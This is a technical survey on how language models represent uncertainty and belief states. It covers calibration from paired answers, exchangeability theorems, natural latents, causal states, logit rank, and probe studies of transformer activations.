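In *Experts Don't Cheat*, Johnson, Tarlow and colleagues (2024) consider a model that answers requests about the digits of π. It may give "That is 7" a low probability because it has not learned the digit, or because many other answers are also true, such as "It's an odd number". Most questions in a training set come with only one answer, so they propose collecting two independent answers to each question, for example from two experts, and training the model to predict the first answer and then the second with the first in view. They call it cheating when the first answer changes the prediction of the second. If the model's prediction already matches the true distribution of answers, the first answer gives it no useful information, so cheating does not help.

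The theorem behind this idea concerns calibration. A model is calibrated if answers to which it gives a probability of 70% occur 70% of the time, and likewise for every other probability. A calibrated model can still be far from the truth in each case. If half the coins in a collection always land heads and half always land tails, a model that cannot distinguish them is calibrated if it predicts a 50% chance of heads for every coin. Johnson and colleagues call a model second-order calibrated if it also correctly estimates how much the true probabilities vary and covary among the cases it does not distinguish. They prove that a model calibrated on pairs of answers is second-order calibrated, and that every second-order calibrated predictor corresponds to exactly one calibrated predictor of pairs.

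For a single answer y, the variance is

V(y) = p(y) × (p(y | y) − p(y))

where p(y) is its probability as the first answer and p(y | y) its probability as the second when the first was also y. For the fair coin this is 0.5 × (0.5 − 0.5) = 0. For the secretly chosen coin it is 0.5 × (0.82 − 0.5) = 0.16, which is the epistemic variance calculated above. Its square root is 0.4, the distance from 0.5 to the true probability of heads under either coin.

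The ratio C = p(y) / p(y | y) also bounds errors. If the model is calibrated on pairs, the share of its answers that have a true probability of zero is at most the average of 1 − C. Johnson and colleagues asked their model for the 2,506th digit of π, which it had not learned. "Sure, that's six" became about four times as probable once it had appeared as the first answer, so its C was about 0.25, and a filter that requires C to be near 1 would reject it.

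They tested the method on three tasks. In the first, networks predicted how a group of more than 50 people had labelled ambiguous pictures, and estimated the squared error of their own predictions. The error in these estimates was 0.009 for the best network trained on pairs and 0.039 for the best of the other methods. When the researchers made the task harder by adding classes and scrambling part of each picture, these errors rose to 0.011 and 0.089. In the second task, a transformer with 19 million parameters, trained from scratch, made statements about the digits of π. The share of false statements was usually slightly below the bound. But C was sometimes above 1, which is impossible for a calibrated model, and in rare cases it reached about 10,000, mostly after a malformed first answer.

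The third task was a game in which a path across a frozen lake might contain an unsafe patch. The demonstrators always knew where the patch was, but the model could see it only half the time. Plain imitation would lead the model to cross at random when it could not see the patch. Filtering by C removed the crossings in those cases and left only the paths around the lake.

These results show that a model can learn to distinguish ignorance from chance, even with imperfect calibration. They do not justify applying the same calculation to an ordinary chatbot. In most writing, a second answer to the same question is not an independent draw, because people repeat themselves and copy one another. When an answer makes its own repetition more likely, the increase reflects both ignorance and this habit of repetition. The choice of pairs also determines what counts as the fixed fact. Pairing two answers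 from the same expert, rather than from different experts, holds fixed that expert's opinions and style as well as the question.

### From a sequence law to a hidden variable

The coin examples start with a hidden variable and derive the distribution over sequences from it. Three theorems work in the opposite direction, deriving a hidden variable from a symmetry of the distribution.

De Finetti's theorem applies to exchangeable sequences, those whose probability does not change when the items change places. For coins, this means that HHT, HTH and THH are equally probable. If an infinite sequence is exchangeable, there is a prior Π such that

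P(x₁, …, xₙ) = ∫ θ(x₁) × … × θ(xₙ) Π(dθ)

for every n. Here θ is a list of token probabilities, and θ(x) is the probability it gives to token x. The sequence behaves exactly as if someone had drawn θ once from Π and then drawn every token independently from θ.

To see why, suppose a sequence of a million coin tosses contains 900,000 heads. Because the tosses are exchangeable, all arrangements of these heads are equally likely, so the first ten tosses are like ten draws without replacement from an urn with 900,000 heads and 100,000 tails. This is almost the same as tossing a coin that lands heads 90% of the time, because the urn is so large. The difference vanishes as the sequence gets longer, and the unknown proportion of heads serves as the coin's unknown bias.

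The latent variable θ in de Finetti's theorem is the long-run frequency of each token. Only one prior Π over θ is consistent with a given distribution over sequences, and each infinite sequence determines the value of θ. Fortini and colleagues note that θ is also the limit of the next-token predictions as the sequence grows.

The theorem requires an infinite sequence. Suppose we shuffle two cards marked H and T and turn them over in order. HT and TH are equally likely, so the sequence is exchangeable, but no mixture of coins produces it. The two cards are never both H, so every coin in the mixture would need to have no chance of heads, but the first card is H half the time. With a thousand cards, half of them H, the first two are both H with probability 0.2498, compared with 0.25 for a fair coin, so a short piece of a long exchangeable sequence comes close to a mixture of coins.

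The Diaconis–Freedman theorem allows some dependence on order. It requires that the probability of a sequence depend only on its first token and on how often each token follows each other token. AABA and ABAA must then be equally probable, because both start with A and contain the pairs AA, AB and BA once each. If every token also returns infinitely often, the law is a mixture of Markov chains, processes in which the next token depends only on the current one:

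P(x₂, …, xₙ | x₁) = ∫ Q(x₁, x₂) × … × Q(xₙ₋₁, xₙ) Π(dQ | x₁)

The latent variable is the table Q, whose entry Q(a, b) is the probability that b follows a. The long-run frequencies of pairs determine Q, and only one prior over tables fits the law. The condition about returning is necessary. A process that always writes three As and then Bs forever meets the first condition, since no other sequence has the same first token and the same pair counts. But no mixture of Markov chains always writes exactly three As before the first B.

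The ergodic decomposition assumes much less about order. It applies to stationary processes, in which a pattern is equally probable at every position. A stationary process is ergodic if the long-run frequency of every pattern is the same in practically every sequence it produces. A single coin is ergodic, but the secretly chosen coin is not, because some of its sequences are 90% heads and others 10%. Every stationary law P is a mixture of ergodic ones:

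P = ∫ μ M(dμ)

The latent variable is the ergodic source μ that produced the sequence. The long-run frequencies of all patterns identify it, and the weights M are unique.

This generality has drawbacks. The sources can be arbitrarily complicated, and many hidden facts never appear in the decomposition. For example, suppose a process writes HTHTHT… or THTHTH… with equal probability. The starting letter is a hidden fact that determines the whole sequence, but the process has only one ergodic source, because every pattern has the same long-run frequency in both sequences. A hidden state that changes during the text, such as a speaker's mood, is also part of a source and doesn't appear separately in the decomposition.

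In all three theorems, the latent variable is a set of long-run frequencies in the infinite sequence, and it need not be a cause that existed before the text. One can therefore estimate a model's prior by sampling long continuations and measuring their frequencies. If the distribution over sequences is not exactly exchangeable, a weaker condition, the martingale property, can still ensure that these limiting frequencies exist.

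### Latents that explain nothing

Without a condition such as exchangeability, finding a latent variable is trivial. The previous section gave one that works for every distribution over texts, in which each text has its own source. Tosses of a fair coin also have a trivial latent variable, with one source that begins with heads and another that begins with tails, both followed by fair tosses. Before the first toss, the posterior gives each source probability 0.5 and the posterior predictive is exactly right, but the "hidden variable" is just the outcome of the first toss.

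More elaborate descriptions have the same problem. Ray and colleagues remark that every stochastic process has a hidden Markov model that can generate it, if the number of states is unlimited. *Cognitive Constructivism and the Epistemic Significance of Sharp Statistical Hypotheses* (2010) quotes the statistician Brian Everitt's warning that latent variables, such as the "factors" psychologists infer from test scores, "will never be anything more than is contained in the observed variables". Calling a correlation between tests "verbal ability" adds nothing to it unless the model restricts what verbal ability can do. Everitt still thought such variables useful as stand-ins for the concepts of a theory.

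The fewer free parameters a description has, the more it restricts the distribution. An arbitrary distribution over sequences of ten coin tosses has 1,023 free parameters, one for each of the 1,024 sequences except the last, whose probability follows from the rest. A latent variable that consists of the whole text needs all 1,023, because it doesn't restrict the distribution. If the tosses are exchangeable, only the number of heads matters, and 10 parameters remain. If the tosses come from a mixture of two coins, there are 3 parameters, the two biases and the prior. If those 3 parameters give all 1,024 probabilities correctly, we have learned something about the distribution.

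### Which restrictions could text satisfy?

The three theorems apply to infinite sequences, but texts are finite. One can make a text infinite by repeating the end-of-text token forever, but then every text has the same long-run frequencies, so the latent variable does not distinguish between texts. If one instead joins independent documents end to end, the resulting stream has the long-run frequencies of the whole collection, and a document's author becomes a temporary hidden state rather than an ergodic source. To treat the author as a source, one has to imagine each document continuing forever in the same manner.

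Word order also matters, as Ray and colleagues illustrate by rearranging "I kid you not" as "I not you kid". Larger units, such as the reviews on a product page or the solved examples in a prompt, may come closer to being exchangeable, although rearranging examples changed the accuracy of the networks that Xie and colleagues trained. The Diaconis–Freedman condition can also be based on the last k tokens instead of only the last one, but it becomes weaker as k grows and rules nothing out once k reaches the length of the text.

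Conditional independence requires different parts of a text to be independent given the latent variable. This can hold for a finite text, but it is hard to reconcile with a low-dimensional latent variable. Two chapters of a novel share a language, author, setting, plot, character names and past events. A variable that accounts for all these links is nearly as large as the novel.

A narrower hypothesis about a few features of the text is more likely to be testable. Suppose the opening of a story leaves it unclear whether the writer is British or American. An observer could calculate a model's joint probabilities for several later choices, such as "colour" or "color" and "lorry" or "truck". The hypothesis that these choices are independent given the writer's variety of English has 2k + 1 free numbers for k choices, one for the prior and two for each choice. An arbitrary distribution has 2ᵏ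 − 1. With two or three choices, the hypothesis has no fewer free numbers than an arbitrary distribution. With four it has 9 instead of 15, and with ten it has 21 instead of 1,023, so it could easily fail to fit the model's probabilities.

Requiring one latent variable to serve in many contexts makes the claim even stronger. With ten prompts and ten choices each, an observer who may fit a new pair of sources to every prompt has 210 free numbers, while one who must keep the same sources and change only the posterior over them has 30. Ordinary text could meet this requirement at least approximately, because the requirement doesn't assume endless documents or interchangeable words. It would still fail where the prompt affects the choices other than through the posterior, for instance if a story about an American visitor to London makes "truck" more likely without changing the spelling.

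### Latents that different modellers would share

Even with such restrictions, the same distribution can have several descriptions. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, ask when one modeller can be certain that another's latent variable contains their own. In their setup, two Bayesian agents, Alice and Bob, make the same predictions about two observed variables, X₁ and X₂, but may explain them with different latent variables. X₁ and X₂ must be independent given each agent's latent, a condition they call mediation. A latent is natural if it also satisfies redundancy, which means that it can be determined from X₁ alone and from X₂ alone.

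The standard example of a natural latent is the temperature of a gas at equilibrium. The temperature can be determined from either of two distant portions of the gas, and once it is known, the details of one portion give no further information about the other. The choice between coins A and B is similar if X₁ and X₂ are successive blocks of ten tosses. The blocks are independent given the coin, and either block almost determines which coin it is, leaving on average only about 0.003 bits of the initial 1 bit of uncertainty. If X₁ and X₂ are single tosses, 0.47 bits remain, so the coin is not a natural latent.

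The redundancy condition rules out trivial latents. A variable that consists of all twenty tosses makes the two blocks independent, but the first block alone doesn't determine it. For a fair coin, the only natural latent is a constant, as it should be, because there is nothing to infer.

Wentworth and Lorell prove that Alice's latent is a function of every latent Bob could use if and only if hers is natural. If hers is natural, each block alone determines it, so it is information the blocks share. All shared information has to pass through Bob's latent, since the blocks are independent given it. Conversely, Bob can choose X₁ or X₂ as his latent, since both trivially satisfy mediation. If Alice's latent is a function of every latent Bob could use, it must be a function of X₁ alone and of X₂ alone, which is redundancy. So two natural latents for the same observations always carry the same information.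 If the conditions hold only approximately, so does the conclusion, with an error that depends on the errors in the conditions.

Natural latents do not always exist, and the obvious hidden variable may not be one. If a coin's bias can be any number from 0 to 1, no finite batch of tosses determines it exactly. Wentworth and Lorell therefore consider a coarser variable, the median of 1,000 tosses, that is, whether heads or tails came up more often. Two batches usually have the same median. The true bias determines the median to within about 0.058 bits, according to the discussion of *Natural Latents* on the forum LessWrong.

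In the same discussion, one author warned that anyone trying to apply the results directly to language models is probably "very deeply confused". The results are also not always robust when two agents' predictions agree only approximately, as is usual when comparing a model with a person or another model. This second problem does not arise for rival explanations of a single model's sequence law, because by construction they give exactly the same distribution over texts.

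A whole document may well have no natural latent. Every page of a novel reveals its language, but the pages are not independent given the language, because they also share a plot. A variable that includes the plot comes closer to making them independent, but a single page does not reveal it. Half of the theorem still applies, so any latent variable that makes the pages independent must determine anything that every page reveals by itself. Two explanations of the same model may therefore divide up author, subject and plot differently, but if both make the pages independent, both must contain the language.

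## Belief states: summaries of the past that suffice for the whole future

A text usually has the same author and language throughout. Other hidden facts change, such as which character is speaking or whether a bracket is still open, and predicting well requires tracking them. A belief state is a summary of the text so far that keeps everything useful for predicting the rest.

Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025), in *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, give a formal definition. Let X₁, …, Xₜ be the tokens so far and bₜ a summary computed from them. Then bₜ is a belief state if, for every bounded function f of the remaining tokens,

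E[f(Xₜ₊₁, …, Xₙ) | bₜ] = E[f(Xₜ₊₁, …, Xₙ) | X₁, …, Xₜ]

The function f can be any numerical feature of the continuation. If f is 1 when a story ends happily and 0 otherwise, the two sides are the probabilities of a happy ending given the summary and given the full text. A belief state therefore preserves the probability of every future event. *The Belief State Transformer* (Hu, Ahn and colleagues, 2024) equivalently defines a belief state as a summary that is enough on its own to sample continuations with the right probabilities.

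The complete text so far is always a belief state, so the interesting ones are shorter. For tosses of the secretly chosen coin, the number of heads minus the number of tails is enough. The definition relates a summary to a probability distribution over texts, without requiring hidden variables or anyone who holds beliefs. That distribution can be the training data's or a model's own. If the model has learned the data imperfectly, a summary that suffices for one may not suffice for the other.

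### Updating a posterior over hidden states

In a hidden Markov process, which Xie and colleagues assumed as the source of their training documents, the posterior over the current hidden state is a belief state. Suppose an observer gives probability η(i) to each hidden state i. Let T(x, j | i) be the probability that a process in state i writes token x and moves to state j. The probability that the process writes x and ends up in state j is then Σᵢ η(i) T(x, j | i). Once the observer has seen x, Bayes' rule divides this by the total probability of x:

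η′(j) = Σᵢ η(i) T(x, j | i) / Σₖ Σᵢ η(i) T(x, k | i)

The two coins are the special case in which the hidden state never changes.

*Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the update with a process that writes a 0, then a 1, then a random bit, and repeats forever. We can name its three hidden states "zero", "one" and "random", after what it writes next. An observer who starts reading at an unknown point gives each state probability 1/3.

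Suppose the first token is 1. The process can't have been in "zero". With probability 1/3 it was in "one", which always writes a 1, and it would now be in "random". It was also in "random" with probability 1/3, but that state writes a 1 only half the time, so this case has probability 1/3 × 1/2 = 1/6, and the process would now be in "zero". Dividing 1/3 and 1/6 by their sum, 1/2, gives a posterior of 2/3 for "random" and 1/3 for "zero".

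Suppose the next token is 0. If the process was in "zero" (1/3), it is now in "one". If it was in "random" (2/3) and wrote a 0 (1/2), it is now in "zero". Each case has probability 1/3, so the posterior is 1/2 for "one" and 1/2 for "zero". If the third token is 1, the process must have been in "one", and the observer knows that it is now in "random".

| Text so far | "zero" | "one" | "random" | Probability that the next token is 0 |
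|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| 1 | 1/3 | 0 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| 1 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| 1 0 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1/2 |

The posterior over the current hidden state is enough to predict the whole future because that state fixes the probability of every continuation, whatever came before. Two texts that lead to the same posterior therefore have the same distribution over continuations.

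### Same next token, different futures

Three of the four texts in the table give the next token a 50% chance of being 0, although their posteriors differ. As with the fair coin and the secretly chosen one, joint predictions tell them apart, and here two tokens are enough:

| Text so far | 0 0 | 0 1 | 1 0 | 1 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1/6 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/6 |
| 1 0 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
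| 1 0 1 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 | 0 |

A summary that kept only the next-token probability would mix these cases up, so it would not be a belief state.

A network can even predict every next token perfectly when the vector it predicts from doesn't contain a belief state. Hu and colleagues prove this with a language of two equally likely texts, ACA and BCB. After the first letter, the next is always C, so the network can use the same vector for A and for B. That vector then doesn't indicate whether the text will end in A or B. A transformer can still predict the last letter without carrying this information forward in a single vector, because at the next position it can attend to the first letter.

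Training a network to predict several later tokens separately does not solve the problem. In another of their examples, the texts are DAA, DBB, SAB and SBA, so D is followed by two equal letters and S by two different ones. After either D or S, the second letter is equally likely to be A or B, and so is the third. A network can therefore use the same vector for D and S and still predict each later letter as well as possible. It needs to remember whether the text began with D or S only if it must predict both letters jointly.

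The number of tokens a joint prediction must cover depends on the source. Teoh and colleagues call a source k-observable if the distribution over the next k tokens determines the distribution over everything after them. The zero-one-random process is 2-observable. They expect k to be very large for long texts, since a detail on the first page of a detective story may not matter until the last page.

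### Causal states

One can also define belief states without assuming hidden variables. Computational mechanics, a theory that grew out of research on chaotic physical systems, does so by grouping pasts. Shalizi and Crutchfield, in *Computational Mechanics*, put two pasts in the same group if they give the same distribution over all futures, and call each group a causal state.

One can find these groups by first putting together pasts that give the same probabilities for the next token. In the zero-one-random process, the empty text, 1 0 and 1 0 1 start in one group for this reason. Comparing probabilities for the next two tokens splits this group into three. Comparing longer futures continues the splitting until all the pasts in each group give the same probabilities for every future. The zero-one-random process has seven groups. After at most three tokens, the text is in one of the three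 groups that correspond to knowing the hidden state. The original definition uses infinitely long pasts, for which only these three groups remain. The other four are called transient states.

Causal states are belief states by construction, and they have a simple update rule. The current causal state and the next token together determine the next causal state. For a past h followed by a token x, the probability of a continuation f is

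P(f | h, x) = P(x, f | h) / P(x | h)

Two equivalent pasts agree on both probabilities on the right, so they also agree about the future after x and stay equivalent.

The causal states are also minimal, because any other grouping of pasts that predicts equally well can only divide them further, apart from cases of probability zero. *The Origins of Computational Mechanics* (2017) therefore describes the causal states and their transitions as a process's unique optimal predictor of minimal size. One measure of size is the entropy of the current state, which is log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits, for the zero-one-random process.

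Two pasts can lead to different posteriors over hidden states but the same causal state. Suppose a process has two hidden states and tosses the same fair coin in both, moving to state 1 after heads and state 2 after tails. The posterior depends on the last toss, but the probabilities of future tosses never change, so the process has only one causal state.

Causal states are causal in a deliberately weak sense, in which one kind of event causes another if the second reliably follows the first. Each causal state is reliably followed by the same distribution of futures, but it need not be a cause in the way that a text's author is.

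There can also be infinitely many causal states. The two coins have one for each possible value of heads minus tails. In ordinary writing, a later passage may quote the opening word for word, so any two different openings give at least slightly different probabilities for what follows. An exact list of the causal states of English would probably be almost as long as the list of possible texts. A useful description therefore has to use similarities between pasts that are not exactly equivalent.

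### A table of histories and futures

We can find such similarities by writing the sequence law as a table. Each row is a history, each column is a possible continuation, and each entry is the probability of that continuation after that history. The table of two-token continuations above is a small piece of the full table for the zero-one-random process.

The rank of a table is the smallest number of rows from which one can produce all the others by adding multiples of them. In the small table, the row for the empty text is 2/3 times the row for 1 0 plus 1/3 times the row for 1 0 1, so its rank is 2 although it has three rows. For a hidden Markov process with k hidden states, the rank of the full table is at most k. The proof takes one line:

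P(f | h) = Σᵢ ηₕ(i) v_f(i)

Here ηₕ is the posterior after history h, and v_f(i) is the probability that a process in state i produces f next. Every row is therefore a weighted sum of the same k rows, one for each hidden state.

Researchers can compute any entry of this table from a language model without guessing what the model's hidden variables are. But the table's rank can be very large even for simple behaviour. Suppose a process writes 20 random bits and then repeats them. After the first 20 bits, each of the 2²⁰ possible histories has its own certain continuation, so no row is a weighted sum of the others. The table has rank 1,048,576, and a hidden Markov process would need at least that many hidden states to produce these texts.

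### Low rank in the logits

Golowich, Liu and Shetty (2025), in *Sequences of Logits Reveal the Low Rank Structure of Language Models*, look for low rank in logarithms of probabilities instead. For a text y and a vocabulary Σ, they define the mean-centred logit of the next token z as

L(z | y) = log P(z | y) − (1/|Σ|) Σ log P(z′ | y), summed over every token z′ in Σ

A softmax turns the logits back into probabilities by exponentiating them and rescaling the results to add up to 1. In the new table, each row is a history h and each column is a pair of a future f and a token z. The entry is L(z | h, f), the logit of z as the next token after h followed by f. A model has logit rank d if every table of this kind has rank at most d.

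With this change, the copying process needs a state of only n + 1 numbers for n bits, or 21 numbers for 20 bits, to approximate the distribution as closely as one likes. The state stores each bit and a constant. When a bit has to be repeated, a large multiple of its stored number makes the right token almost certain.

Golowich and colleagues computed such tables for OLMo models with 1 and 7 billion parameters, and for versions of Llama, Gemma and Mamba with 1 to 1.4 billion, the last of which is not a transformer. Their largest tables had about 10,000 histories and 10,000 futures, taken from different passages of Wikipedia, with the 50 most likely next tokens for each future. They also tested smaller tables from scientific papers, computer code, mathematics and general web text.

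They measured the rank from the table's singular values, which show how much each additional dimension contributes to the table. The i-th singular value was roughly proportional to i^(−α), with α about 0.536 for the larger OLMo model and slightly above 1/2 for most of the others. When α is above 1/2, a fixed number of dimensions is enough for any given relative error, however large the table, whereas below 1/2 the number needed for a small error grows in proportion to the table's size.

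Training produces this structure. For an untrained OLMo model, α was 0.374. Across training checkpoints of the smaller OLMo model, the error of low-rank approximations dropped sharply early on and then rose slowly. The network's last layer does not by itself explain the structure. It computes the next-token logits from a vector much shorter than the vocabulary, which limits the rank of the table for a single next token. This puts no useful limit on the table for longer futures, because the vector can change in arbitrary ways as the text goes on.

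The evidence that a small state suffices is weaker than the phrase "low rank" suggests. With α = 0.536, the relative error in the logits of a very large table would fall only as r^(−0.036), where r is the number of dimensions, so halving the error would take more than 200 million times as many dimensions. The estimate of α also tended to fall slightly as the tables grew, and it is already close to the threshold. *Provably Learning from Modern Language Models via Low Logit Rank* (Golowich, Liu and Shetty, 2025) reports that the average error for a 1-billion-parameter OLMo model fell roughly as r^(−0.1), so halving it would take about a thousand times as many dimensions. The experiments do show a regularity that holds across different kinds of network and that untrained networks lack, but they do not show that a short vector captures a language model's future behaviour in detail.

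### A state that is not a posterior

If the logit rank is exactly d, there is a belief state with d numbers. Golowich and colleagues prove that a model of texts with a fixed length has this property at every position if and only if one can write it as an input-switched affine network, a simple kind of network with a memory vector x:

P(next token | text so far) = softmax(Bₜ xₜ₋₁), and then xₜ = A(zₜ, t) xₜ₋₁

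The matrix Bₜ turns the memory into logits. After the model writes the token zₜ, the matrix A(zₜ, t) updates the memory. This matrix can differ for each token and position. One direction of the proof is short, because the logits after any future f are a fixed linear function of the memory after the history h, so each row of the table is a combination of d fixed rows. For the other direction, we choose d histories of each length whose rows generate all the others. The memory is the set of weights that express the current history's row as a combination of the chosen rows, and adding a token changes these weights linearly.

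This resembles updating a posterior, but the numbers in x are not probabilities of hidden states, since they can be negative and need not add up to 1. They also weight logits instead of probabilities. With posterior probabilities of 0.9 for coin A and 0.1 for coin B, averaging the coins' probabilities of heads gives 0.82, while averaging their logits with the same weights and converting back to a probability gives 0.85. Low logit rank is therefore a different hypothesis from the latent posterior account with a few hidden states. The two coins have a probability table of rank 2, but the rank of their logit table grows without limit as the sequences get longer. For the copying process, the logit table has the smaller rank.

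### Training a network to form belief states

Next-token prediction does not force any one vector to be a belief state, so Hu and colleagues changed the training task. One network reads the beginning of a text, another reads the end, and the system learns to use the two resulting vectors to predict both the token after the beginning and the token before the end. If it does this perfectly for every beginning and every end, the vector for the beginning must be a belief state. This is because the system can use that vector and an empty ending to sample the last token of the text, then the second-to-last token given the last, and so on backwards until the text is complete. It uses no other information about the beginning, so the vector must contain everything relevant to the continuation.

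The Belief State Transformer was tested on a puzzle about a map with several paths leading out from a centre. The network receives the list of connections and a goal, and must write the path from the centre to the goal. Ordinary next-token training teaches a transformer to follow a path it has started, but not to choose the right path, so with five paths it succeeds about one time in five. The Belief State Transformer solved all three kinds of map in the test.

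Teoh and colleagues use a method that needs less computation, next-latent prediction. They add a small network that predicts the transformer's final vector at the next position from its final vector at the current position and the next token. They prove that the vector is a belief state if it gives the right next-token probabilities and the small network's predictions are exact. The proof works backwards from the end of the text. At the second-to-last position, the only future is the last token, so the right next-token probabilities are enough. At any earlier position, the vector gives the probabilities of the next token, and together with that token it determines the next vector, which is already known to suffice for the rest. The vectors in the ACA and BCB example fail the second condition, because the transformer used one vector for both A and B, and the small network would have to predict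 two different vectors from that vector and the same next letter, C.

Their experiments suggest that the method helps, though less with ordinary text than with puzzles. They trained transformers on 91 million random routes through Manhattan, written as lists of turns. On held-out routes, every transformer's top prediction was always a legal turn. But two routes that reach the same intersection with the same destination should also have the same continuations. The ordinary transformer gave them the same continuations in 65% of test cases, and the transformer trained with next-latent prediction did so in 71%. In the other 29%, the intersection and destination were not enough to determine the model's continuation, so they were not a belief state for its sequence law. When the researchers forced random detours on the models, next-latent prediction raised the share of valid routes from 85% to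 95%.

Teoh and colleagues made the path puzzle harder by using a fixed set of 200,000 training maps. The Belief State Transformer began to fail on the largest maps, while next-latent prediction stayed close to 100%. In language models with 1.3 billion parameters, the better of two versions of next-latent prediction raised average accuracy on eight benchmarks only from 58.8% to 59.2%, and its next-token predictions were slightly worse. They left the Belief State Transformer out of that comparison because it trained at less than a third of the speed. The theorem guarantees a belief state only when both kinds of prediction are exact, which none of these networks achieved.

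### Coordinates and long rollouts

Even an exact belief state can be written in different sets of numbers. For the two coins, the posterior for coin A, its log odds, and heads minus tails all carry the same information. *Predictive Latents for Autoregressive Language Models* (Hong, 2026) gives the equivalent result for a network's last layer, where multiplying the final vector by any invertible matrix G and the output weights by the inverse of G leaves every next-token probability the same. The individual numbers in the vector, and the distances between vectors, therefore have no fixed meaning. The size of a next-latent error also depends on the coordinates. Dividing all the vectors by 10 and multiplying the output weights by 10 makes the squared error 100 times smaller without improving the predictions.

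A network can also achieve a small next-latent error when its vectors carry no information about the text. If it produces the same vector for every text, it can predict the next vector perfectly, but it can predict tokens only from their overall frequencies. Next-latent prediction therefore has to accompany ordinary training on tokens.

Conversely, good token predictions can accompany a state that drifts. Hong considers a vector with a component that wanders at random and has no effect on the tokens. Next-token predictions can then be perfect, but when each vector is predicted from the previous prediction, the expected squared error grows in proportion to the number of steps. The drift is harmless here, but it would matter in a system whose later computations use that component, such as one that reasons by feeding its vector back into itself without writing tokens.

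How quickly errors can build up depends on whether the prediction rule shrinks or stretches differences between vectors. Suppose that each step adds a typical error of at most 0.01 and multiplies existing differences by at most L. By Hong's bound, the typical error after 50 steps is at most about 0.1 if L is 0.9, 0.5 if L is 1, and 11.6 if L is 1.1. Real errors may be smaller because they may partly cancel. Some of the error in Hong's examples is unavoidable, because the rule predicts the next vector without using the next token. The small network of Teoh and colleagues does take that token as input, and its predictions remained useful for several steps. When it drafted Wikipedia text for the 1.3-billion-parameter model to check, the model accepted an average of 4.6 tokens per draft, in addition to the one it would have produced anyway, although training had covered only two steps ahead.

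A small average error per token can also hide a large error about the future. Suppose every text in a language has 1,000 letters. It begins with A or B, continues with 998 Cs, and ends with the letter it began with. A model that doesn't retain the first letter predicts the Cs perfectly but gives A and B equal probability at the end. Its average loss per token is 0.0007 nats above the minimum, yet half the texts it generates end with the wrong letter.

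## Evidence that networks encode belief states

Ordinary next-token training does not force a network to store a belief state in any single vector, so researchers have to test whether trained networks form belief states anyway. Most of these tests use linear probes fitted to the correct posterior, so the clearest results come from small networks trained on artificial data, for which the posterior can be calculated exactly.

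### A fractal in the activations

Shai and colleagues trained transformers on sequences from a hidden Markov process called Mess3, which has three hidden states and three tokens, A, B and C. Each state has a different most likely token. In one version of the process, the hidden state stays the same with probability 0.7 and changes to each of the others with probability 0.15. The process then emits the current state's most likely token with probability 0.6 and each other token with probability 0.2. An observer who sees A and then B should assign probabilities of 0.32, 0.51 and 0.17 to the states whose most likely tokens are A, B and C, respectively.

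A posterior over three states is a point in a triangle where each corner stands for certainty about one state. Each new token moves the point. The points for all possible sequences form a fractal, a pattern that contains ever smaller, distorted copies of itself.

The researchers recorded the 64 numbers in the final residual stream for every possible input and fitted a linear probe to the exact posteriors. The probe's estimates reproduced the fractal. A probe with 64 inputs might create the fractal by itself, so they ran controls. When they fitted the probe on 20% of the data, its error on the other 80% was about the same as before. They also shuffled the posteriors among the inputs, which keeps the fractal but breaks its connection to the text. The probe fitted to the shuffled data placed every point at the centre of the triangle. The fractal also emerged gradually during training, and the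 probe's error fell along with the network's loss.

The Mess3 result may only reflect next-token prediction. With three states and three tokens, the next-token probabilities determine the posterior, so any network that predicts the next token well must have the posterior in its final layer in some form. A second process, RRXOR, is a harder test because many of its 36 distinct belief states share the same next-token probabilities. RRXOR generates bits in groups of three: two random bits, then a third that is 1 if the first two differ and 0 if they are the same. To an observer who knows where a group begins, the first bit gives no information about the second but affects which pairs of bits can follow.

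The network represented these belief states distinctly. The researchers measured the distance between each pair of belief states in the probe's output. Distances between the true posteriors explained 95% of the variation in these measurements (R² = 0.95), while distances between the next-token probabilities explained only 31%. No single layer contained the whole belief state, and the probe succeeded only when the researchers gave it the activations of all the layers together. The final layer needs to supply just the next prediction, so distinctions that matter only for later predictions can disappear before it.

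Accurate prediction also does not require the encoding to be linear. Shai and colleagues mention a hand-built transformer that predicts RRXOR perfectly without encoding the belief states linearly. It is therefore an empirical finding that training produces a linear encoding.

### How attention approximates Bayes' rule

Bayes' rule computes each posterior from the previous one, but a transformer's attention layers add up information from all the earlier tokens at once, giving each a weight. Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, studied how transformers with a single attention layer cope with this on Mess3. They found that attention computes an approximation:

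estimate = P(state) + Σ (P(state | this token alone) − P(state)), summed over the tokens so far

Each token contributes the change it would cause if the observer had seen no other token. In Mess3, this contribution is multiplied by 1 − 3x for each step back in the text, where x is the probability of moving to each of the other states. In the version above, x is 0.15 and the factor is 0.55, so a token three steps back counts for about a sixth as much as the current one.

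The sum is close to the correct posterior after a mixed text, but it overshoots when a token keeps repeating, because each contribution ignores what the other tokens have already established:

| Text so far | Sum of contributions | Bayes' rule |
|---|---|---|
| A B | 0.35, 0.53, 0.13 | 0.32, 0.51, 0.17 |
| a long run of As | 0.93, 0.04, 0.04 | 0.82, 0.09, 0.09 |

A second part of the network, which works on each position separately, then corrects the estimate. Piotrowski and colleagues found that the activations between the two steps formed a fractal with a different shape from the final one, as the formula predicts. The attention weights also decreased with distance at the predicted rate.

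The theory made a more surprising prediction for x above 1/3. The factor 1 − 3x is then negative, so a token should count in favour of a state at one distance and against it at the next. Attention weights cannot be negative, so a single attention head (a unit with its own set of weights) cannot do this. Networks with one head did learn an incomplete version of the geometry and predicted worse, and adding a second head solved the problem.

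These results are stronger evidence than a successful probe, because they connect the posterior to the operations that produce the network's output. But they cover only one family of processes and very small networks. The formula fits best when the probability of the favourite token is between 0.2 and 0.6, and the fit gradually worsens outside that range.

### Several hidden variables at once

Real text has many hidden variables, and the number of combinations of their values grows quickly. Five variables with three values each have 243 combinations, so it takes 242 numbers to specify a posterior over them. If the variables are independent given the text, ten numbers are enough, two for each variable.

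Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers learn factored representations*, tested which of these forms a transformer learns. They ran five independent processes side by side and assigned a single token to each of the 432 combinations of outputs, so nothing in a token showed that it had five parts. Three of the processes were versions of Mess3. The states of the other two also vary in two dimensions but are not probabilities of hidden states.

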